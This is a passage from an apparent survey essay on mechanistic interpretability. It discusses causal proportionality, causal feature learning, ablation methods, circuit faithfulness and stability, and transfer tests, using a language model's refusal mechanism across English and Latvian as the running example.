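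Proportionality comes closer to a rule. It requires describing a cause in enough detail to account for the effect and no more. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that holds up to 20 pounds. The picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, so giving its exact weight as the cause is too specific. Similarly, if the model refuses whenever head A's activation is above 5, giving an activation of 7.31 as the cause of a refusal is too specific.

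Stephen Yablo, who introduced the idea in 1992, illustrated it with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, the cause is that the target is red, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Brightly colored" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores bright green. James Woodward adapted the idea to experiments. In his version, a description of the cause should convey when each alternative effect would occur and leave out differences that don't change the effect.

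Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this condition is too weak. Suppose we compare a scarlet target only with a cyan one. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so "scarlet or cyan" satisfies Woodward's condition as well as "red or not red" does, because each value of the cause goes with a different effect. We still have a reason to prefer "red or not red", because we can infer what happens with scarlet and cyan from the rule that the pigeon pecks only at red targets, but we can't infer that rule from those two shades.

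Franklin-Hall anticipates this kind of move and replies that it goes too far. If the best description is the one that covers the most possibilities, the best cause of the pigeon's pecking would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation of the cerebellum", and so on through every other way to make it peck. Adding a preference for causes that work under many background conditions doesn't help, because someone can write those conditions into the description too. The cause then becomes the complete list of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck.

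For refusals, that list amounts to "whatever makes the model refuse", and the claim that M works in Latvian is circular again. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the range of alternatives in advance. Allowing only the target's color to vary, for example, excludes food and tickling, and "red or not red" is then the coarsest description that captures every difference in pecking. The evaluator has to choose the range on other grounds, because proportionality doesn't determine it.

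### Causal feature learning

Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method for machine learning, causal feature learning. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) introduced it for images that cause some behavior. The method starts from a set of detailed states and groups those that have the same effect. If Y is the output, two states x₁ and x₂ belong to the same class when

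P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y

Here do(x) means that the researcher sets the state to x rather than waiting for it to occur. The resulting classes are the coarsest division of the states that preserves their effects on the output, so two states share a class exactly when they have the same effect. For the pigeon, the method would divide all the shades into red and not red.

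To apply this to a language model, an evaluator could take the activation patterns of heads A and B as the states, set each pattern on many prompts, and count how often the model refuses. The figures in this table are invented:

| Pattern set by the evaluator | Refusals on English prompts | Refusals on Latvian prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both strong | 99% | 99% |
| Only A strong | 99% | 40% |
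| Only B strong | 30% | 30% |
| Neither strong | 2% | 2% |

On English prompts, the first two patterns have the same effect, so the method merges them and finds three classes. On Latvian prompts there are four. An evaluator who worked only in English would conclude that B makes no difference when A is strong, and would then predict a 99% refusal rate for Latvian prompts on which only A is strong, when the true rate is 40%. Adding a little Latvian to the data hardly helps. If 1% of the prompts are Latvian, the average refusal rate for the second pattern is 98.4%, which is easy to mistake for 99% with some noise.

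The classes depend on the inputs because the heads are only part of the network, and their effect depends on what the rest is doing. An evaluator could avoid this dependence by defining the state as all the activations at one layer, across every token. These activations determine everything the later layers compute, whatever the language. But then almost every prompt produces a different state, so a new prompt will rarely produce one the evaluator has measured. The method can therefore find the right level of detail for a given set of inputs, but it doesn't by itself justify extending the result to other inputs.

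Chalupka and colleagues also studied how to group states using observational data, without intervening. The corresponding rule, set out in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), groups states together if the output has the same observed probabilities after each of them. This rule may separate states that have the same causal effect on the output. Suppose a head D responds to swear words, which are more common in the dataset's dangerous requests. D's activity will then predict refusals even if changing it has no effect on them.

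According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, researchers can almost always get the causal classes by merging observational ones, without splitting any. The exceptions have measure zero among the possible probability distributions. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalizes the theorem and describes the last step, merging the observational classes that have the same effect. Eberhardt, one of the method's developers, says in slides that a few experiments are enough to test which distinctions are causal. The slides list three assumptions: the variables have a limited number of values, the effect doesn't feed back on the cause, and a technical condition on hidden common causes holds.

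This saves the most work in fields where experiments are difficult. Eberhardt's example is the climate, where the method identified El Niño. When a language model's weights are available, interventions are easy to run, and the evaluator can often test the causal classes directly. The theorem relates two ways of dividing the same states, so it doesn't remove the dependence on inputs.

### Heads, neurons and features as units

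Causal feature learning also requires researchers to choose what the states describe. This can be attention heads, neurons or the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts, and the choice affects what researchers count as the same mechanism.

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons were too hard to interpret and that a circuit made of them would be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the second belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They measured each circuit's faithfulness and its completeness, which is how much of the behavior remains when the researcher ablates the circuit. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both, so they were about as small and faithful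 as circuits of autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the combined output of a layer of neurons instead of the neurons' own activations, which alone made the circuits about 100 times larger.

So size and faithfulness don't show that features are the better unit. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. But a circuit of neurons may still be too detailed to understand. Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never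 changed its top answer. They conclude that researchers need principled ways to cluster neurons, which means researchers must still choose a level of detail when they form the groups.

Their circuits also distinguish a neuron at one token from the same neuron at another. This is reasonable for sentences built on one template, but it would make comparisons between languages difficult. The word that makes a request dangerous may come third in English and seventh in Latvian, so two circuits could have the same neurons performing the same functions and differ only in the token positions.

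Counting parts doesn't settle which unit is simplest either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that counting gives very complex and very simple entities the same weight. A circuit of ten heads isn't necessarily simpler than one of 200 neurons, because a single head can do much more than a single neuron.

Features raise a further problem, which is how similar two of them have to be to count as the same. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) in eight languages. They translated a set of 7,745 potentially harmful questions and had other language models judge whether each answer was harmful. For each language and layer, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted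 harmless ones. They then compared these lists in two ways:

- Identity overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Direction similarity measures how closely the features in one list match their nearest counterparts in the other, judged by the directions in which they change the model's activations. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

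The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the study's clearest case, which compares the features that predict harmful answers in Hindi with the features that identify a prompt as Hindi, direction similarity was the better guide to what an intervention would do. In Qwen's late layers, the identity overlap was 0.090, but the direction similarity was 0.570. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the five harm features at a late layer, Qwen wrote substantially less of its answers in Hindi. An evaluator who looked only at identities would have concluded that harm and Hindi were almost separate in this model. In Gemma, where the direction similarity at the ablated layer was 0.041, the answers stayed in Hindi.

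Comparisons between languages show how the two measures are related. At layer 19, the Vietnamese and Chinese safety features had these scores:

| Model | Identity overlap | Direction similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Gemma | 0.111 | 0.223 |
| Qwen | 0.428 | 0.809 |

With five features in each list, an overlap of 0.111 means one shared feature, and 0.428 means three. A shared feature has a similarity of 1 with itself, so one raises the average to about 0.2 and three raise it to about 0.6. In Gemma, nearly all of the similarity therefore comes from the one shared feature. In Qwen, the two unshared features in one list must also point in directions related to the two in the other, with an average similarity of about 0.5. Whether Vietnamese and Chinese use "the same" safety features in Qwen depends on whether the evaluator counts these related features as the same.

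Upadhyaya and Sikdar describe features with different identities but similar directions as "functionally similar but mechanistically distinct". Their measures don't establish either claim. Two features that push the model in the same direction have different functions if they respond to different things in the prompt. Features with different identities may also be part of the same mechanism, because autoencoders sometimes split what could be one feature into several.

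The choice of unit also affects what researchers conclude about English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that, in the late layers of all three models, English shared the fewest safety features with other languages. In Llama's late layers, its identity overlap with other languages was at most 0.033 and its direction similarity at most 0.091. But they also cite Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, who found that a single refusal direction extracted from English generalized to other languages, and Xianhui Zhang and colleagues, who found a small set of safety neurons that languages share. These results are compatible because a direction from English can cause refusals in Hindi even if the five features that best predict harmful answers differ between the two languages. But an evaluator could accurately cite one study as evidence of the same mechanism and another as evidence of different mechanisms.

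The feature comparison has another limitation for an evaluator who wants to predict refusals in an untested language such as Twi. Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose each language's features by how well they predicted the model's answers in that language. To do the same for Twi, the evaluator would need the Twi answers that the comparison was supposed to predict. The evaluator could instead select features in the tested languages and check how they behave on Twi prompts, but this would be a different measurement, and the study's figures don't show how well it works.

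Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a better basis for choosing a grain than size or familiarity. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy (how well it fits the data available when it was proposed) from its fruitfulness (how well it fits data that weren't available then). A very fine description can always gain accuracy by adding distinctions. An evaluator with results in 30 languages could use 20 of them to describe M at several grains, predict the failure rates in the other ten, and keep the coarsest description that predicts them well. If all 30 languages are widely used, good predictions are still weak evidence that the same grain will work for Twi.

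## Deciding which parts belong to the mechanism

An evaluator who has chosen attention heads as the unit still has to decide which heads belong to M. A search over English refusals might return 20 heads with one choice of settings and 35 with another, on the same model and prompts. The difference matters when the evaluator tests Latvian prompts, because all 20 heads on the short list may respond to danger in Latvian while many on the long list don't.

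### The question behind each setting

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Every ablation tests a counterfactual, which is a claim about what the model would do if some of its parts behaved differently. Changing a setting of the ablation changes which counterfactual it tests. The table shows this for the refusal example, in which head A responds to danger and neurons C turn its signal into a higher score for "Sorry".

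| Choice | Option | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| What to cut | Node | Would the model still refuse if every later part received a replacement for A's output? |
| | Edge | Would it still refuse if only neurons C received the replacement? |
| Replacement | Zero | Would it refuse if A contributed nothing at all? |
| | Mean | Would it refuse if A gave its average output over the reference prompts? |
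| | Resampling | Would it refuse if A gave the output it has on one particular reference prompt? |
| Reference prompts | Harmless requests | Does the refusal depend on A's information that the request is dangerous? |
| | Other dangerous requests | Does it depend on A's information about this particular danger? |
| Parts to ablate | The circuit | Does the model need these parts in order to refuse? |
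| | Everything else | Can these parts produce a refusal by themselves? |
| Metric | "Sorry" logit minus "Sure" logit | How much does the preference for refusing change? |
| | Most likely next token | Does the first word of the answer change? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also mentions replacing a part's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least (optimal ablation) and adding random noise to the input. The evaluator then needs a threshold to turn the measurements into a list of parts. The usual target is to recover 80% of the behavior. Another option is to keep every edge whose ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 0.1.

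Ablating the circuit and ablating everything else can give different answers about which parts belong to the mechanism. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, compares a circuit with other sets of heads in Llama models. In one model, the researchers kept one set at a time and set all other heads to zero. Another set preserved more accuracy than the circuit did in several languages, but removing that set from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. A set can do well alone but matter less in the full model because other heads duplicate its work, or because zeroing the other heads also removes some that interfere with it.

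### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, performs it. Their circuit has 26 heads, and its main route has three steps:

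1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on, which makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. One name always repeats in the original sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the circuit is supposed to detect. Averaging over sentences with three names removes that information but keeps the grammar, including the fact that a name should come next.

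On average, the full model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the original. (This is a simple ratio, without the correction for an empty circuit in the faithfulness formula given earlier.)

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these Backup Name Movers to the circuit. Whether the backups belong there depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. They aren't what normally moves the name, but they explain why the model still answers correctly after the ablation. A smaller circuit without them recovered about as much of the behavior, so a faithfulness score like the 87% isn't enough to decide which heads to include.

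Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The circuit and the model did perform alike after the removal of random sets of heads or whole classes, such as all the Name Movers. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their scores 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's score, so the circuit was still incomplete.

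### Changing the score without changing the circuit

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With edges at specific token positions, which is how Wang and colleagues had described the circuit, the median score was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, clearly so for nodes.
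- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more reference sentences raised it. The original study had used about seven per sentence template.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 89%, while dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores on their data too.

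The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants to predict how the model will respond to a given request.

Even complete knowledge of the program a network runs doesn't determine its circuit, because the circuit also depends on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined this with Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One of them computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The edge from the input to its attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this edge under resampling, which leaves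 the positions intact, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys them. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and found that three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

### Neurons that are always on

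Zero ablation can also identify parts that have little to do with the content of a task. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, ten two-choice questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons whose removal most affected the answers. Setting them to zero cut the answer margin (the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed a rough test of transfer, as zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

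But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations barely varied between questions. They were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by only 0.12. The model relies on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

The same pattern would mislead an evaluator who compares languages. Suppose a group of neurons is active whenever the model answers a user, and setting their activations to zero removes refusals in both English and Latvian. The evaluator might report that the two languages share a refusal mechanism, although the group responds in the same way to harmless requests. Replacing the group's activations with those from a harmless request in the same language would expose the mistake, but a comparison with random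 neurons wouldn't.

### Several sets of parts that each suffice

Yavuz's other experiment began with a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from the correct answer, "Scar", to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone (who the main character is) into a run on the full question. This flipped the models' preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did.

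Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all:

| Model | Cases flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest set that flips the answer, across cases | Cases with two non-overlapping sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

In more than half of the flipped cases, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. A researcher who had found only one of them could have shown by a sound experiment that it was enough, but would have been wrong to call it *the* mechanism. The threshold matters here as well, because many small changes can flip the answer when the model's original margin is small. Non-overlapping sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose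 the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is tentative. Yavuz also studied only small models and neurons selected for their individual effects, and intervened only at the last token of each prompt.

Larger circuits have too many subsets to test. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tried to get around this by training models to run a behavior through fewer connections. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average about an eighth as many edges as those a standard search found in the original models. Of the 19 circuits small enough to test every subset, 11 contained no smaller set that worked, but one kept 12 edges when three would have been enough.

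In the median ordinary circuit of matching accuracy, no single edge's removal lowered accuracy by five percentage points or more. An evaluator who required each edge to meet that threshold alone would often conclude that the circuit has no parts, even though the edges together produce the behavior.

The boundaries of the condensed circuits also depend on the ablation. Senthil Kumar replaced the activations on removed edges with those from a matched prompt that has a different answer. With mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation fell to zero accuracy, one with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 in Llama-3.2-3B. A third, with 512 edges in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 92%. Ordinary circuits that left out a similar share of the network were similarly sensitive, so the extra training doesn't explain the drop. The ordinary circuits that still worked under a different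 ablation generally kept most of the network. Any two behaviors would therefore share most of their parts, which makes these circuits nearly useless for telling mechanisms apart.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. An ordinary circuit of the same accuracy had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit describes a model with slightly altered weights, so we can't use it to correct the original list. But it shows that about two thirds of the named heads, plus a few others, can be enough to perform the task.

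### Rerunning the search

The circuit found can also depend on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the settings fixed and changed the prompts to test how much. They used EAP-IG, a common method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of ablating every edge. They bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing 100 new datasets from it at random with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried paraphrases and new prompts from the same generator.

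They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the same calculation as the identity overlap of features described earlier, but applied to edges. Averaged over models and tasks, the index was 0.561 for bootstrapping, 0.790 for fresh prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits with 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at an index of 0.561 and about 89 at an index of 0.8.

Rewording the prompts disturbs the circuit less than resampling them, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information. The paraphrase average also leaves out one of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues think the general mechanism may be fairly stable under rewording even though individual edges change. Their index counts every edge equally, so it can't distinguish a circuit with a stable core and a changing fringe from one that changes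 throughout.

Some of the variation is in the model itself. Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, without the gradient shortcut, and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The shortcut adds error, and estimates made with it often varied by more than their average size.

Changing the search method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet they shared only three edges. The same comparison for the IOI task is less informative about circuits that work, because the IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more.

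### What a stability guarantee covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical guarantee against one kind of instability. They repeat a circuit search many times, deleting each prompt from the dataset with probability p before each run. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and rule it out if it is absent from more than a share τ of them. They leave any other component undecided and omit it from the circuit.

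Now suppose someone edits r prompts in the dataset. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the edited prompts and so gives the same result as before. The edits can therefore lower the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which means

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For the IOI task, with 100 prompts, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, this allows nine edits, each of which can add, delete or replace a prompt. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

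The paper states that the circuit stays unchanged under such edits, but it proves only that each component keeps its majority. A component that appears in 90.1% of runs could fall to 85.1% after a single edit, count as undecided, and drop out of the circuit. Someone who repeats the whole procedure on slightly edited data may therefore get a different circuit, although no component will switch from clearly in to clearly out.

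The guarantee also assumes one search method with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover a change from resampling to zero ablation. It doesn't show that the components are the right ones, because a mistake that the search makes on every subset of the data will also be certified. It also doesn't cover a new class of inputs, since translating 100 English prompts into Latvian takes 100 edits, far more than nine.

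Anani and colleagues do report experiments on new kinds of input. On a harder version of the IOI task with distracting clauses, their certified circuit answered 91% of prompts correctly, compared with 85% for an uncertified one. They chose the settings that scored best on those prompts, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. The bigger problem for an evaluator is that the full model scored only 79%. The certified circuit must therefore have differed from the model on at least 12% of the prompts, which makes it a poor guide to when the model will fail.

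### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Miller and colleagues argue that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the parts that work out that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take it for granted that a name comes next. This fits Craver's position that a mechanism's boundary is objective once someone has fully specified the phenomenon, with the ablation settings counted as part of the specification.

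Yavuz's capital questions support this reading. The answers depend on the 12 neurons being active, but apparently not on anything in them that differs between questions.

But the reading doesn't explain all the variation. Bootstrapping leaves the question unchanged and still gives different circuits because of ordinary estimation error. Estimation error also explains why two formulas for the same effect of the same edge can rank it differently. Using more prompts, or exact ablations instead of estimates, reduces this error. No amount of data will reduce Yavuz's non-overlapping sets to one, because the question "which neurons are enough to flip the answer?" is well defined and has several correct answers.

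A circuit can also support correct predictions when its boundaries are disputed, which would be surprising if those boundaries were arbitrary. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John, the name already repeated, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that the heads behaved on the new sentences in ways their analysis doesn't cover.

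An evaluator making the argument about untested languages wants to know whether the parts that respond to danger in English also do so in Latvian. The replacement activations should therefore come from harmless requests that otherwise match the prompt, including its language. Replacing a Latvian prompt's activations with averages from English text would also remove the information that the text is Latvian, so the answer could change for reasons unrelated to danger.

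A poor choice of ablation method can reverse the conclusion about whether two groups of inputs use the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on different groups of inputs. Under resampling, circuits in every model worked slightly better on the group they came from. Under mean ablation this advantage wasn't statistically significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence on its own, because the larger models' accuracy collapsed almost completely under that method. But an evaluator who used only resampling could have mistaken an artifact for evidence of different mechanisms.

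Other findings, such as the backup role of some heads in the IOI circuit, don't seem to depend on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for these backup heads by ablating heads in combination instead of one at a time. Its score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 across zero, mean and resample ablation and random noise, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by their individual effects scored only 0.603 to 0.753, so finding the backup heads reliably requires testing them in combination.

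### A procedure for claiming parts

An evaluator can limit the freedom to choose a convenient boundary by working in this order:

1. Before running the search, write down the counterfactual question and the settings that match it: nodes or edges, replacement, reference prompts, token positions, metric and threshold.
2. Compare the chosen parts with random ones, and also replace their activations with those from other prompts of the same kind. If only zeroing has an effect, the parts probably supply a constant signal.
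3. Repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and on paraphrases, and report how much the circuits overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
4. Repeat the test with other reasonable settings and report every result, including those in which the circuit fails. Say which of the other settings change the question and which only change the estimate.
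5. Ablate the parts that survive and see whether the behavior persists. If it does, look for backups or a second set that suffices.
6. Claim as parts of M only those that survive every change that leaves the question the same. If a part appears only when the question changes, report it with that question.

Suppose the search returns 20 heads and 12 of them survive. The evaluator then has to measure the faithfulness of those 12 again, because parts shared by many circuits may not work by themselves. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the shared core had an accuracy of at most 0.5% under mean ablation in the larger models. If two non-overlapping sets each produce refusals, there may be no shared core. The evaluator should then describe M as either set, and look for both in Latvian before concluding that M is absent.

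## Telling one mechanism from several by exchanging circuits

Suppose an evaluator searches for a model's refusal circuit in English and again in Latvian, and finds two circuits that share only some of their parts. The model may refuse by different mechanisms in the two languages, or the mismatch may come from the search itself, which returns somewhat different circuits even when rerun on prompts of the same kind.

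The amount of overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they implement the same mechanism, because it can depend more on the search method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani ran two search methods on six tasks and five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

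Two circuits that share few edges might still be interchangeable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlap heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups. The paper concludes that the model relies on different circuits for different templates. Exchanging circuits between the groups would test whether one can replace the other.

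### The transfer test

1. Collect two sets of prompts, such as English and Latvian requests, and hold back part of each for testing.
2. Find a circuit on each set, using the same search method, ablation and circuit size.
3. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on both test sets, which gives four scores.
4. Calculate how much worse each circuit does on the other set than that set's own circuit.
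5. Compare these shortfalls with the variation between repeated measurements and repeated searches.
6. Run the whole procedure on a case in which the mechanisms are known to differ, as a positive control.

Rai and colleagues define the shortfall in step 4 as

Δ(A→B) = f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

where C_A and C_B are the circuits found on sets A and B, and f(C, B) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test set B. If the Latvian circuit scores 0.85 on Latvian prompts and the English circuit scores 0.80 on them, the shortfall from English to Latvian is 0.05. Both terms use the same test set, so a set that is hard for every circuit doesn't produce a shortfall by itself.

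Step 5 has to account for noise from both the choice of test prompts and the circuit search. Rai and colleagues estimated the first by drawing 2,000 pairs of resamples from each test set and recording the difference between a single circuit's scores on the two resamples. They took the 95th percentile of these differences as the noise floor, which had a median of 0.056. This floor leaves out noise from the search because the circuit stays fixed. To cover that noise, the evaluator has to extract several circuits from each set and exchange those too.

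Measuring a circuit's faithfulness on Latvian prompts requires running the full model on them, so those prompts are no longer untested. A transfer test can justify pooling the English and Latvian results, but we can't use it to predict Latvian refusals that nobody has observed.

### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the test to a copying task. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. Each prompt takes all its words from one of four frequency bands, based on how often the words occur in the training data, or from a control mix of the bands. The rule for finding the answer is always the same, so any difference between the circuits has to come from the words.

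They used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search method tries removing each edge and keeps the edges whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. They ran the search on each model under five conditions, with three fresh samples of prompts per condition, and extracted 75 circuits.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
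|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own, although their edges differ a little more between bands than within them. This difference is statistically reliable in every model, so comparing edges alone could have led someone to conclude that rare words use a separate mechanism. Repeated searches within one band also found circuits with different edges but similar accuracy. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27% of edges turned up in all three searches, yet across models a circuit's accuracy on another sample's test prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own.

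Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked for a shared core. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Those in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. They attribute this to the model having several routes for the same computation, so that small differences in the prompts change which route the search finds. An evaluator who wants the parts common to 30 languages should therefore start from the edges that most of the languages share, because the edges shared by all 30 may leave out something every circuit needs.

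They report that adding a band's "specific" edges to the strict core helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as it helped that band. These gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and another of their analyses found that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. The percentages therefore seem to repeat the result of exchanging full circuits and add little independent evidence.

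To check whether the test would have found separate mechanisms if there had been any, they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a table memorized in training. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized rule on neurons. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly and had an overlap of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and exchanging them lowered accuracy in choosing between the two rules' answers from 99.9% to 57.7%.

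Two mechanisms in a large model may share many parts, which would probably make them much harder to tell apart than the ones in this control. An evaluator of refusals could build a harder control by training a copy of the model to refuse any request that contains a certain code word. If ablation shows that these refusals don't depend on the heads that respond to danger, the transfer test should separate them from ordinary refusals. If the test fails to do so, a successful exchange between English and Latvian is weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism in both languages.

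Two mechanisms can also use the same edges. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which signals make each attention head attend where it does. A signal is what one component contributes along a particular direction in activation space. When they compared four languages on the task of identifying the indirect object, the model reused its components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. Exchanging circuits could easily miss this difference, because a circuit that keeps an edge keeps whatever the edge carries. The English and Latvian refusal circuits might therefore be interchangeable even though head A picks up danger from different signals in each language. An evaluator could then claim that the two languages share components, but couldn't claim that they share signals.

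### Keeping only the chosen edges

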